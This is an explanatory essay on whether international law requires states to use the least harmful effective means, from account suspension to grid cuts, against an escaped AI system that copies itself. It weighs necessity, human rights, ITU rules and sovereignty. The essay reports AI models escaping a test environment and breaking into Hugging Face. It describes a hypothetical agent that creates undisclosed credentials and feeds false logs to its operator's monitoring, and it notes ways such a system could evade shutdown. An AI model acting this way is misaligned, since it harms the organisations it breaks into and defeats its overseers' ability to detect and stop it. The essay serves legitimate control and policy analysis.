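# Whether international law requires the least harmful effective means against an AI system that copies itself

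## What can stop an AI system that copies itself, and what else does each measure shut down?

A state that breaks a rule of international law to meet a danger may have to show that no less harmful measure would have worked. Several bodies of law contain versions of this test, usually called necessity. Where the test applies in full, the state must use the least harmful effective means, which is the measure that does the least harm to others among those that would achieve the aim.

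An AI system that has escaped its operator's control and can start working copies of itself on other computers would be an awkward case for that test. Such a migrating AI system could run in commercial data centres, next to the computing of hospitals, banks and public offices. A state could have the hosting company suspend a single customer, or it could cut the electricity to the whole building, which would affect bystanders much more. No court is known to have ruled on such a case, and no known treaty or official state position deals with it. Lawyers therefore have to argue by analogy from rules that states and judges made for other emergencies. To do so, they first need to know what has to stop, who can stop it, and who else uses the same equipment.

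### What a running system consists of

A large AI model is stored as files containing its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its output for a given input. The model runs only when the weights are loaded into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, and a serving program supplies input and collects output. In an AI agent, another program repeatedly sends the model's output to other software as commands and returns the results as new input. The agent needs network access to do this. On rented machines, it also needs an account with a means of payment and the credentials to log in (passwords, keys, access tokens).

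A copy stops running if it loses its chips, serving program or electricity, but the weights stay on the disk, and anyone with access to the disk can start the system again. A complete shutdown therefore requires stopping the computation and securing the files, but most emergency measures only stop the computation.

A system migrates when it rents or breaks into another machine with suitable chips, copies its weights there and starts the serving program. The second copy does not depend on the first. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, report for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, 2026). The sites that could house a copy are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced the model.

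An agent can do a lot of damage elsewhere without moving itself there. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributed the intrusion to a combination of its models, one of them unreleased. Although the agents reached other firms' systems, they ran as jobs in OpenAI's research environment, so OpenAI could stop them by ending those jobs.

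OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the decisive alert to 19 July and the first containment measures to 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported every workload of that model family shut down and had locked the weights away. They then found one more checkpoint, a saved version of the weights that had been running with little traffic, and stopped it on 29 July, ten days after the alert. All of this took place inside the company's own research environment. OpenAI was also rebuilding compromised systems during those ten days, so the delay is a poor measure of how fast an off switch works. It is better evidence of how hard it is to list every running copy, and a state dealing with copies on other people's machines would start with a much less complete list.

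Finding the system can be difficult in itself. Hugging Face could reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events and recognised that an autonomous agent was behind them, but it did not know which model powered the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives tracing by IP address (the number that identifies a machine or network on the internet) as one example of how authorities might get to the hardware. However, the address a victim sees may belong to a machine that only relays the traffic. In the paper's optimistic scenario, the copies sit in a few data centres that authorities can easily find and switch off. In its pessimistic scenario, many copies run on consumer hardware or on a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and tracking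 them down could be "effectively impossible".

### From a password to the power line

Colgan and colleagues group the possible responses into six ranked levels. Cutting power comes last because it is the least precise and the most disruptive.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
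| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | There are many private parties to reach, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
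| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

A deployer is a firm that uses a developer's model. Transit providers carry traffic between networks, and internet exchanges are places where networks connect. A colocation operator rents out space, power and lines for computing equipment in a shared building.

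The ladder describes authority inside the United States and leaves out international coordination. It also covers only agents that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, so it is optimistic about stopping an AI system that migrates. According to the ladder's source, shutdown is unlikely to work against an agent that moves faster than people can detect it and issue an order, and some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device.

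The order of the rungs seems to depend more on whose cooperation the authorities still have than on what bystanders lose. Shutting down a facility, on rung 4, takes a hospital's servers there offline along with everything else, while blocking one address, on rung 5, may leave the hospital unaffected. A lawyer looking for the least harmful measure therefore can't simply start at the bottom rung and work up.

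**Revoking credentials.** Whoever issued a password or key can revoke it, often within minutes, and replace it about as fast. Only people who shared that credential are affected. During the July incident, Hugging Face had already replaced two stolen credentials by the time OpenAI's staff found them. But a job already running may continue after its key stops working, until someone ends it, and nobody can revoke a key they don't know exists. Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing relationship, so no complete inventory exists, and it supplies false logs, so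 the firm's own monitoring shows nothing.

**Suspending the workload.** In a provider-level suspension, the cloud or hosting company stops the system's jobs and disables its accounts and credentials. Other customers' workloads keep running because software divides the hardware into separate virtual machines for each customer. The commands should take minutes, but identifying the right account, reaching someone with authority to act and deciding whether to believe the warning can take much longer. If the company keeps the disks, it can easily undo the suspension, and it preserves the weights and logs as evidence. The harm falls on the account holder, who may be an innocent business whose account the system has taken over, and on anyone who relies on that business.

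The measure does not reach accounts that nobody has linked to the system, or any other provider. Barnett and colleagues propose strict identity checks at cloud companies to slow the spread, but these would help only if they were in place beforehand. The operator of a colocation building may have no software access to a tenant's machines. It could instead switch off or unplug that tenant's cabinets, which is cruder but still leaves other tenants' machines running.

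**Stopping the model at the developer.** When every copy runs on the developer's own service, the developer can stop them all and restart them later. Politicians who talk about "kill switches" often mean something like this. DW reported that the proposal US Representative Ted Lieu has defended would have the AI company disable or throttle a number of technical processes, without a physical switch. To avoid delays from human involvement, OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face incident, with the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). These procedures do not yet have a track record. The same article notes that strong AI systems run across many computers, so they cannot be stopped by unplugging a single machine.

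None of this stops copies that have already escaped, and the side effects can be larger than they look. If the escaped system is a copy of a model on sale, withdrawing the model takes it away from every paying customer while the escaped copies keep running. In the Brown scenario, the developer could not help because its licence gave it no operational control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

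**Blocking routes or addresses.** In a routing measure, network operators block or divert traffic to and from particular addresses. A single operator can install or remove such a filter quickly. Reaching every operator whose lines lead to the system takes longer, and Colgan and colleagues stress that any missed path is a problem. The side effects depend on who else uses the address. Several customers can share one, and cloud companies reassign addresses, so a block may also cut off a clinic's booking page or the next customer to receive the address. While the block holds, it cuts the system off from its victims and from new machines, but the system keeps running, and one with a second address or a second copy gets around the block.

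The operator of a data center, or the carriers that serve it, can cut all of its outside connections. This takes every tenant offline, but the servers keep running, the data stay intact, and reconnecting the lines restores most services. A hospital that keeps its records there can still treat patients, but it can't open those records until the connection is restored. A facility-level shutdown turns the machines off as well. Unless the operator closes the databases properly first, data may be lost and the restart takes longer. Both measures need a cooperative operator or a court order.

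**Cutting grid power** may be the weakest measure when taken alone, because large data centres keep batteries and generators for outages. One summer day in 2024, a standard mechanism for protecting equipment caused 60 of the more than 200 data centres in Virginia's "Data Center Alley" to drop off the grid together and switch to on-site generators (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators*, 2025). In July 2026, a line fault in Ashburn, Virginia, sent data centres to backup power and took more than 3 gigawatts of load off the grid almost at once (pv magazine, *Flexing their intelligence*, 2026). That same month, the US Department of Energy told East Coast data centres to run on their generators so that residents could use the grid's power for air conditioning (Hale, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, 2026).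 Some AI companies are also building their own power supply. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* puts Anthropic's investment in on-site gas turbines at $3.4 billion.

A state that cuts the supply to a district may therefore leave homes and shops without power while the data centre keeps running. Disconnecting only the data centre can also cause harm. Quartz (2026), citing an incident report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, reported that the grid operator PJM and the utility Dominion rushed to prevent widespread blackouts when facilities in Fairfax County, Virginia, all switched to generators at once. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* describes lights flickering in homes from Washington to Chicago after one data centre disconnected. These were sudden losses of demand. Grid operators could prepare for a planned cut if they had some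 warning, but this would delay the shutdown.

Cutting the power to a data centre stops its machines only if someone shuts off the generators too. Firefighters in the United Arab Emirates did both on 1 March 2026, for reasons unconnected with AI. Objects had struck an Amazon data centre and started a fire, and the fire department shut off power to the facility and its generators, according to a notice from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), quoted by 404 Media. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. Kalia and Soni reported for Reuters that authorities had cut power to two clusters of data centres, that AWS expected restoration to take at least a day, and that the outage had affected financial institutions. People in the UAE could not pay for a taxi, order food or check a bank balance, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian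 Drone Strikes*.

The power cut caused only part of this. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that drones had hit two of the facilities directly and that AWS blamed physical damage for the long recovery. A power cut alone would probably have caused less disruption, but the episode still gives a fair idea of who depends on one cloud region. It also shows that local authorities with people on site can stop both power sources, and that the company may not control when they come back on.

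It is doubtful that officials could do the same on purpose, against the owner's will, even inside one country. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut a system's power fast enough. If private firms don't act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court. They think the case for a power cut is strongest in a mid-level emergency, with a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation.

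Officials would shut down the grid only after more precise measures had failed, and the Brown report lists four ways those measures could fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. The system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may not agree in time that control has been lost, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for deciding this. A capable system could cause all four failures by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, so the Brown report would not attribute their occurring together merely to bad luck.

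If copies have spread far beyond data centres, milder measures will not be enough to stop the system. *How to kill a rogue AI*, an article in Vox, suggests that stopping it might require "killing the internet, or large parts of it". Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three options for RAND, which are a global internet shutdown, high-altitude electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics over a wide area, and specialised AI built to counter the rogue one. Barnett and colleagues say it is unclear whether shutting down such a widely spread system is technically feasible. Legal argument about milder measures is therefore most relevant earlier, while the system still runs in places with identifiable owners and locations.

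### The running example

State A discovers a migrating AI system on rented accelerators in a data centre in State B. State A is the acting state, which orders or carries out the measure, and State B is the host state, whose territory contains the data centre. The same building serves a hospital network and a payment processor. Investigators see signs of a second copy in State C, such as a large data transfer to an address there, but have no proof. The cloud provider offers to suspend the account within thirty minutes.

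State A could accept the offer. It could also press for a routing measure, which would leave the system running and might disrupt the hospital's traffic if the two share an address. Or it could seek a site or regional cut, which would end power or connectivity for the whole data centre or the area around it. The hospital would then lose access to its hosted records, and the shops would be unable to take card payments, for hours or perhaps days.

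If there is a copy in State C, none of these measures stops it. Unlike the suspension, the site cut would also stop anything undetected in the building in State B, such as a second account under another name. It would also work if the system had compromised the provider's administration software so that the order to suspend never took effect. The site cut is not obviously faster than the suspension, because somebody has to reach the power supply and the generators, while the provider's staff already have access to the controls.

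### Necessity and proportionality

Two legal tests bear on State A's choice, and people often confuse them. Under the necessity test, a judge compares measures to see whether a milder one would have worked. The proportionality test is whether the harm a measure does is acceptable given what it responds to or achieves, even if no milder measure exists.

Suppose the system in State B is about to disable hospitals in several countries, and suspending the account would stop it. State A cuts the site's power instead. A few hours without records and card payments may well be acceptable to avert such a danger, so the power cut could pass a test of proportionality. It still fails the necessity requirement, however great the danger, because suspending the account would have averted the same danger with far less harm.

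Now suppose the system has taken over the provider's administration software, so only a site cut would work, but all it does is use stolen computing time. State A meets the necessity requirement because no milder measure is available. Taking a hospital network offline to stop the theft of computing time would still be disproportionate, so State A would have to tolerate the system until it has a better measure or the danger grows.

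The first test depends a good deal on how State A describes its aim. If the aim is to stop the copy in State B, the suspension may be fully effective. If the aim is to end the system everywhere, no measure in State B achieves it on its own, and State A can't defend the site cut by pointing out that the suspension would have left State C untouched, since the site cut would too. The most likely aim is to lower the chance that the system spreads or does harm in the next few days, which makes effectiveness a matter of degree. To use invented figures, the suspension might have an 80 per cent chance of stopping everything in the building, and the site cut 95 per cent. Someone who wants the best available odds will call the suspension ineffective, while someone concerned about the hospital will call it good enough. The definition of the least harmful effective means does not settle the dispute,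 because it covers only measures that "would achieve the aim", and State A doesn't know whether either would.

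## When does a shutdown need a justification in international law?

State A has to settle that dispute only if some rule requires it to compare the two measures. International law imposes no general duty to use the mildest means available. A government that unplugs a whole building of its own servers to stop one program is wasteful, but other states have no legal complaint.

A duty to compare the harm from different shutdown methods can arise in two ways. Some obligations include this comparison, so a state breaches them by doing more harm than necessary. Human rights treaties are the main example. With other obligations, the comparison matters when a state tries to excuse a breach. Where neither applies, the choice between suspending one account and cutting power to a district is a matter of policy.

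### Breach comes before justification

Conduct is an internationally wrongful act, the legal term for a violation of international law, if it is attributable to a state and breaches an obligation that the state owes. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, takes this definition from the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but Schmitt regards them as a reliable restatement of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow and accept as binding.

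A state needs a justification only when both elements are present. That justification may be the affected state's consent, self-defence, or a countermeasure (an otherwise unlawful, non-forcible act meant to make another state stop its own breach). Failing those, the state may plead necessity, the defence in Article 25 for an act that was the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. The availability of milder means matters more for some of these justifications than for others, so State A has to know which one it is relying on.

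Conduct counts as a state's own when one of its organs acts, such as the army or a cyber agency, or when a private firm or group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A hosting company's suspension of an account because the customer broke its terms of service meets neither condition. If State A merely passes on a warning and the company decides for itself, State A has nothing to justify, even if the company shuts down every server in the building. The company's customers might sue under their contracts, but international law would not oblige it to choose the milder measure.

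It can be hard to tell a warning from an instruction. An official who phones the provider and mentions its operating licence has done more than pass on information. Schmitt concedes that the legal meaning of "instructions or direction or control" is somewhat unclear, and that the evidence of such a link to the state may be weak.

### A government that acts at home

Suppose the building stood in State A. The government could order the provider to suspend the account, or the utility to cut the power, without asking any other state. Its main obligations would be to the people who depend on the building.

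Most states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to seek and receive information. A loss of connectivity affects that freedom for everyone in the area. The Covenant also protects life, which an outage at a hospital can endanger. It does not include a right to property, so a business that loses its account would need to rely on another treaty, such as the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights.

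*General Comment No. 27* (1999) includes the test of milder means. It is the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the article on freedom of movement in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the committee monitors. A lawful restriction must be suited to its protective purpose, be the "least intrusive instrument" among those that might achieve the result, and be proportionate to the interest it protects. The committee calls all three requirements proportionality, although in this subject the second is called the necessity requirement.

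The same United Nations committee repeated the formula in General Comment No. 34, on freedom of expression. For example, a ban on commercial advertising in one language, meant to protect the community that speaks another, fails the test of necessity if the state could protect that community without restricting expression. The existence of such an alternative is enough for the ban to fail, and the committee does not weigh the value of the protected language at that point.

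In the case of the building, the formula would require State A's officials to explain why they had not simply accepted the suspension. A carefully drafted emergency law would not excuse them, because the UN Human Rights Committee applies the test both to a law and to the authorities who carry it out. The state must also show the precise nature of the threat and the need for the specific action it took. For freedom of expression, the committee expressly refuses to measure the right by a "margin of appreciation", the latitude that some courts give governments.

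The word "might" in the formula helps the hospital, because a measure that might work belongs in the comparison from the start. If the formula covered only measures certain to succeed, State A could dismiss almost any suspension as unproven. The wording does not settle how likely a measure must be to work.

There are reasons to be cautious about applying this to a migrating AI system. General comments do not bind states as the treaty does, though courts give them weight. The committee was also thinking of travel bans and censorship. It expects a state to show a direct and immediate connection between the expression it restricts and the threat. A hospital's traffic has no such connection with an AI system two rooms away. That counts against the site cut, which silences many people unconnected to the danger. Suspending the system's account restricts very little human expression, unless the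 account belongs to a business whose customers use it to communicate.

Under the United Nations comment on expression, restrictions on websites, internet service providers and similar systems should generally be specific to content, and generic bans on the operation of particular sites and systems are incompatible with the Covenant. Blocking one address comes closer to meeting this standard than cutting off a region. But the committee that wrote the comment was addressing governments that suppress information, and stopping a program from copying itself is a different aim. A court would probably adopt the preference for narrow measures without treating every emergency disconnection as banned censorship.

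**Emergencies.** Article 4 of the Covenant lets a state derogate from (suspend) some of its obligations during an officially proclaimed public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only to the extent "strictly required by the exigencies of the situation". "Extent" most naturally covers both how long a shutdown lasts and how large an area it affects. A government could suspend freedom of expression, but it would still have to explain why it took a whole region offline when disabling one account would have been enough. The state can never suspend the right to life, so proclaiming an emergency would not excuse an outage that arbitrarily deprived patients of their lives.

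These duties protect people within a state's territory and jurisdiction. It is contested whether State A owes them to patients in State B when it acts from a distance. State B clearly owes them to those patients, whichever government suggested the shutdown.

### The telecommunication rules have no such test

The Constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, is a treaty with almost worldwide membership. Under Article 34 of the 2023 edition, member states keep the right to cut off, in accordance with their national law, private telecommunications that "may appear dangerous" to their security or that are contrary to their laws, public order or decency. More broadly, Article 35 lets a state suspend its international telecommunication service, generally or only for certain connections or kinds of traffic.

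Neither Article 34 nor Article 35 requires a state to choose the mildest effective means. A state does not breach Article 35 merely because it blocks all traffic with State B when it could have blocked one address. But a state that suspends its international service under Article 35 must immediately notify the other members through the ITU's Secretary-General. The notice duty in Article 34 is much narrower. It covers only private telegrams, with an exception where notice itself might endanger the state's security, and the paragraph on other telecommunications contains no such duty. A government that blocks a few addresses under Article 34 may therefore have no duty under that article to notify other states.

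Other provisions of the ITU Constitution might restrain a regional cut. Article 40 requires international services to give absolute priority to telecommunications concerning safety of life, and Article 38 requires states to safeguard the channels and installations within their jurisdiction. Both matter to an ambulance service that loses its connection. But priority over other traffic does not guarantee a service, and Article 35 has no exception for emergency calls. These provisions give State A a reason to keep emergency lines open without clearly forbidding it to suspend the rest.

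A state that has joined both treaties must still meet the human rights test when it cuts telecommunications. A nationwide disconnection may therefore comply with Article 35 but breach the Covenant, because a narrower block might have worked. The ITU rules concern traffic, so they do not authorise anyone to cut a building's electricity or stop programs on its machines. They also do not give State A a right to act inside State B's networks.

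### When the host state agrees, or fails to act

In the actual example, the building is in State B, where consent is the simplest basis for anything State A wants to do. State B's government must give that consent freely, through someone with authority to do so. The provider's offer to suspend the account is useful, but a company can't waive the rights of the state in which it operates.

Consent also covers only what the state agreed to. If State B agrees that State A's technicians may stop one workload, its consent does not cover shutting down the building when the job proves harder than expected. If State A stays within those limits, State B cannot complain that it should have used a gentler method, unless State B made that a condition. The hospital's patients keep their own rights, and State B must meet the human rights test when it decides what to allow.

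State B has duties of its own. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The duty of due diligence comes from this ruling. It depends on what the state knew and what it could reasonably have done. A government that did not know about the system in the building has not breached this duty merely because the system did damage abroad. Once State A has sent State B the address, the account name and the provider's offer, State B has little basis for claiming ignorance.

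The duty of due diligence is uncertain for a migrating AI system for two reasons. First, governments disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts listed a version of it among voluntary norms of responsible behaviour. Second, that version covers territory used for internationally wrongful acts, which a system with no state behind it cannot commit. The *Corfu Channel* wording is broader and fits better, because a system that disables State A's hospitals is plausibly interfering with State A's rights even if nobody sent it.

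If the duty applies, State B probably meets it by having the provider suspend the account, as long as this stops the harm. Due diligence does not require State B to black out a district when a command from the provider is enough, and State B's duties to the hospital's patients also weigh against a blackout. If State B knows about the system and refuses to act, it may be in breach, and State A may be able to take countermeasures. State B's failure does not by itself give State A a right to send its own people into State B.

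### A remote operation without consent

Suppose State B does not answer, and State A's cyber agency breaks into the provider's administration software and stops the workload. The agency is a state organ, so its conduct is easy to attribute to State A. The dispute is over whether that conduct breached an international obligation.

Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, set out the British government's position in 2018. He argued that current international law has no specific rule against violating sovereignty by interfering in another state's computer networks, beyond the ban on coercive intervention. If he is right, State A needs no justification for the suspension. It might not need one for remotely switching off the whole building either, as long as it did not coerce State B or use force.

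France and the African Union, whose position represents 55 states, take nearly the opposite view. They treat any unauthorised access by a state to another state's information infrastructure as a violation, whatever its effects, according to *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026). On this reading, State A commits a breach as soon as it logs in, so it needs a justification for even the mildest measure.

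The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* falls between these positions. It is a 2017 statement of the law by experts working under a NATO-accredited centre, edited by Schmitt. Kurosaki places most Western and like-minded states, including Japan, near it. These states accept that sovereignty is a rule, but look for physical damage, a loss of functionality, or interference with an inherently governmental function before finding a violation. Schmitt describes the prevailing view as covering at least a permanent loss of functionality and operations that make the owner repair or replace equipment. He finds little agreement about operations with lesser effects.

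On this middle view, whether State A needs a justification depends partly on the amount of harm. A suspension that leaves the disks intact and that the provider can reverse in minutes probably falls below the threshold. A remote shutdown that corrupts the hospital's database so badly that engineers have to replace equipment would cross it. States have said too little about the case in between, such as a six-hour outage that affects the whole building but causes no damage.

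State A can also violate State B's sovereignty without causing damage, because only State B may enforce laws on its territory. Schmitt gives the example of a police tool that detects crime and then breaks into the criminals' infrastructure in another country to disable it. Without that country's consent, this usurps a governmental function, however little harm it does. If State A's police suspend the account as part of a criminal investigation, the operation closely resembles Schmitt's example. State A would do better to describe it as defence against an ongoing attack, though this may not persuade State B.

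Schmitt finds the view that sovereignty is a binding rule more defensible. He edited the manual, so he is not neutral, but in 2020 he could cite France, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Austria and Switzerland in support, and he found no other government that had publicly adopted the British position. Kurosaki reads the 2021 US statement as accepting that some cyber operations may be unlawful without saying whether sovereignty is itself a binding rule.

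Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the French and African position because more governments now treat model weights and computing infrastructure as national security assets and want legal protection against foreign access to them. He admits that states do not make customary law by majority vote. His strongest examples are also cases where someone copies the weights or poisons the training data and the system keeps running with no visible damage. A shutdown does stop something, so the middle position applies to it more readily. For State A, the disagreement mostly concerns brief and reversible interruptions, which are the kind a careful state would choose.

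Some governments are preparing for operations of this kind. Japan's active cyberdefence framework authorises "remote access and neutralization measures", and Kurosaki, who has advised the Japanese government, explains that Japan relies on its legal position leaving room for them. This is evidence that governments want such powers, but not that the affected states accept them.

**Intervention and third states.** The ban on intervention is less disputed, but State A is less likely to break it. It applies when a state uses coercion over matters that another state may decide freely, and Schmitt includes crisis management among those matters. Suppose State B decides to watch the system for a day while the hospital moves its records elsewhere, and State A shuts down the building before the day is over. State A has taken that choice away from State B. But under the Dutch government's definition,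 which Schmitt quotes, the intervening state must aim to change the other state's behaviour. State A aims to stop a program, so its action would be hard to call coercion.

Cutting off a whole site may also affect governments unconnected to the dispute. Schmitt considers a data centre in Luxembourg that holds Estonian government data and finds it unsettled whether interference there violates Estonia's sovereignty. If the building in State B holds another country's tax records, State A may have to justify the shutdown to more than one government. Suspending a single account largely avoids that problem.

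### An order to the acting state's own company

If the provider has its headquarters in State A and that state's government orders it to suspend the workload in State B, the technical result may be the same as if the company had suspended it voluntarily. The legal position is harder, because a state ordered the suspension.

A state may generally regulate what its nationals do abroad, including companies incorporated under its law. It may not enforce its law on another state's territory without permission, as the Permanent Court of International Justice stated in the *Lotus* case in 1927. The suspension order does not fit clearly under either rule. State A serves the order and threatens the fine on its own territory, and an engineer there may type the command, but the machines that stop are in State B.

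State A can argue that it enforced its law only against a company within its reach. State B can reply that the order's whole purpose was to have an effect on State B's soil. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 offers State A some support, since it requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. But handing over a copy leaves the foreign server running, so the Act is a weaker precedent for ordering a suspension.

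State A's argument is even harder to make if the firm acts on its instructions, because the suspension may then be attributable to State A as its own operation, and the disagreement about remote access applies again. The French position, as Schmitt quotes it, expressly covers digital effects produced by people acting on a state's instructions. Ownership can also weaken the argument, because providers often run foreign data centres through local subsidiaries, and a subsidiary incorporated in State B normally has State B's nationality. State A could then put pressure on the parent company but could not claim the subsidiary as its national.

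State A can avoid most of this by asking State B to issue the order, or by giving the company enough evidence to act under its terms of service. Either route ends in the same suspension without requiring State A to prove that it had no milder option.

### Physical action

If State A's agents enter the building in State B without permission and shut off the generators, they violate State B's territorial sovereignty. The British doubt about remote operations does not apply here, because the agents have physically crossed a border. Bombing the substation would also engage the prohibition on the use of force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, so State A would normally need to show self-defence or have authorisation from the UN Security Council.

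A remote operation may come under the same prohibition if it destroys equipment or injures people on a sufficient scale, so State A can't assume that it has stayed below the level of force merely because it acted remotely.

### Why it matters who is behind the system

In the scenario so far, no state is behind the system. If a hostile government had launched it, the launch could be a wrongful act, and State A might be able to respond with countermeasures or even self-defence. Otherwise, State A would have to rely on consent, a failure of due diligence by State B, or the plea of necessity.

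A state does not escape responsibility for a system it used just because the system acted autonomously. Schmitt argues that a military unit's operation is attributable to its state even if the unit could not have foreseen what its autonomous tool would do. The conduct of a system that escaped from a military operation may therefore still be attributable to a state, although it is harder to treat that conduct as part of the operation once the system has left everyone's control and copied itself for weeks. If the system escaped from a private laboratory, the state where the laboratory is based is not responsible merely because of that location.

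In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested how people in a US government crisis meeting might deal with this uncertainty. They ran a two-hour exercise four times, with small adjustments, at the research organisation RAND, starting in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council and had to recommend a course of action to the president. In the opening turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through digital systems worldwide.

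The players' preferred response depended heavily on who or what they suspected. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They considered these plans mutually exclusive because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its deep cooperation.

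They also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. This is sensible policy, and it works legally at home, where the human rights test applies whatever the source of the attack. Abroad, the available legal grounds depend on who is responsible. If State A isolates a data centre in State B before it knows who launched the system, it can't yet show that a state's breach entitles it to take countermeasures. It would need consent, or it would need to meet the stricter terms of the plea of necessity while the evidence was still coming in.

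Another warning is that not knowing whether more attacks would follow pushed the players towards more aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. Players in every run also doubted that the government could carry out a wide-scale shutdown and asked for precise ways to switch off particular systems. Their ideas for attacking the rogue agent ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

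This is weak evidence of what governments would do. Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 seats, 11 of them in a single run, and analysts filled the rest. The attribution changed in the second turn, but the crisis had also grown worse by then. Smith and colleagues also studied policy choices without analysing whether international law allowed them. The exercise does make it plausible that officials would have to choose when they know least about which justification they have.

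### The cases compared

The table assumes that State A has no special treaty with State B, such as an agreement on joint cyber operations.

| Case | Obligation at stake | Possible justification | Do milder means count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider acts voluntarily | None for the acting state; contracts and domestic law bind the provider | None needed | No |
| A state orders a shutdown on its own territory | Human rights; notice to other states if it suspends international telecommunications | A lawful restriction, or a derogation in a proclaimed emergency | Yes under the human rights test, no under the ITU rules |
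| A state orders its own company to suspend workloads abroad | The host state's sovereignty and its exclusive right to enforce law there, though a breach is disputed | Jurisdiction over the company as a national; otherwise host-state consent, a countermeasure or the plea of necessity | Only if there is a breach and the justification requires it, as the plea of necessity does |
| The host state consents | Its sovereignty, and the rights of the people affected | Consent, within its limits | Not between the two states unless the consent requires it; yes under the host state's human rights duties |
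| A state acts remotely without consent | Sovereignty, with the threshold in dispute; sometimes non-intervention | A countermeasure if the host state is in breach, or the plea of necessity | Yes under the plea of necessity; countermeasures have their own conditions |
| A state uses physical force | The prohibition on force and the host state's territorial sovereignty | Self-defence or Security Council authorisation | Yes in self-defence; under an authorisation, its terms matter |

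## What does the plea of necessity mean by "the only way"?

When State B has neither agreed to State A's operation nor broken an obligation of its own, State A has to rely on the plea of necessity. The International Law Commission worded Article 25 negatively, so a state may not invoke necessity unless it meets every condition. Its act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the acting state owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. Even then, the plea fails if the obligation excludes it or if the acting state contributed to the emergency.

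An essential interest can be something less than the survival of the state. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021), in *The Plea of Necessity*, treat whether an interest is essential as an objective question whose answer depends on the country. A port may be an essential interest for a state that imports its food by sea, but not for one that brings it in overland. A government can't make an interest essential just by labelling something "critical infrastructure". State A should have little trouble showing an essential interest if the migrating AI system is attacking its hospitals.

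The peril is harder to show if the system has so far only copied itself. The Commission requires an objectively established danger, so a fear that something might happen is not enough. The danger must also be imminent, which usually means close in time, although a distant harm can qualify if it is certain enough to come. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* takes a broader view and treats a peril as imminent when the last chance to prevent it is about to pass. That test fits a system about to spread to a dozen countries, since suspending one account achieves little once it has spread.

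Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, warns that this "last window" standard is open to abuse, and he doubts that it is customary law for the plea of necessity. He adds that the further off the harm is, the harder it is to show that acting now was the only way to prevent it. State A would therefore do better to show what the system is about to damage than to rely on its spread.

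### No wrongdoer needed

Unlike a countermeasure, the plea of necessity does not require another state to have done wrong, and even a natural disaster can give rise to it. Arimatsu and Schmitt describe hackers who attack one country from another whose government can do nothing to stop them. That government has not breached any duty of due diligence, so the victim cannot take countermeasures against it. The victim may still plead necessity, because the plea depends on the danger and not on who caused it. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that nobody controls, since it does not require the attackers to be human.

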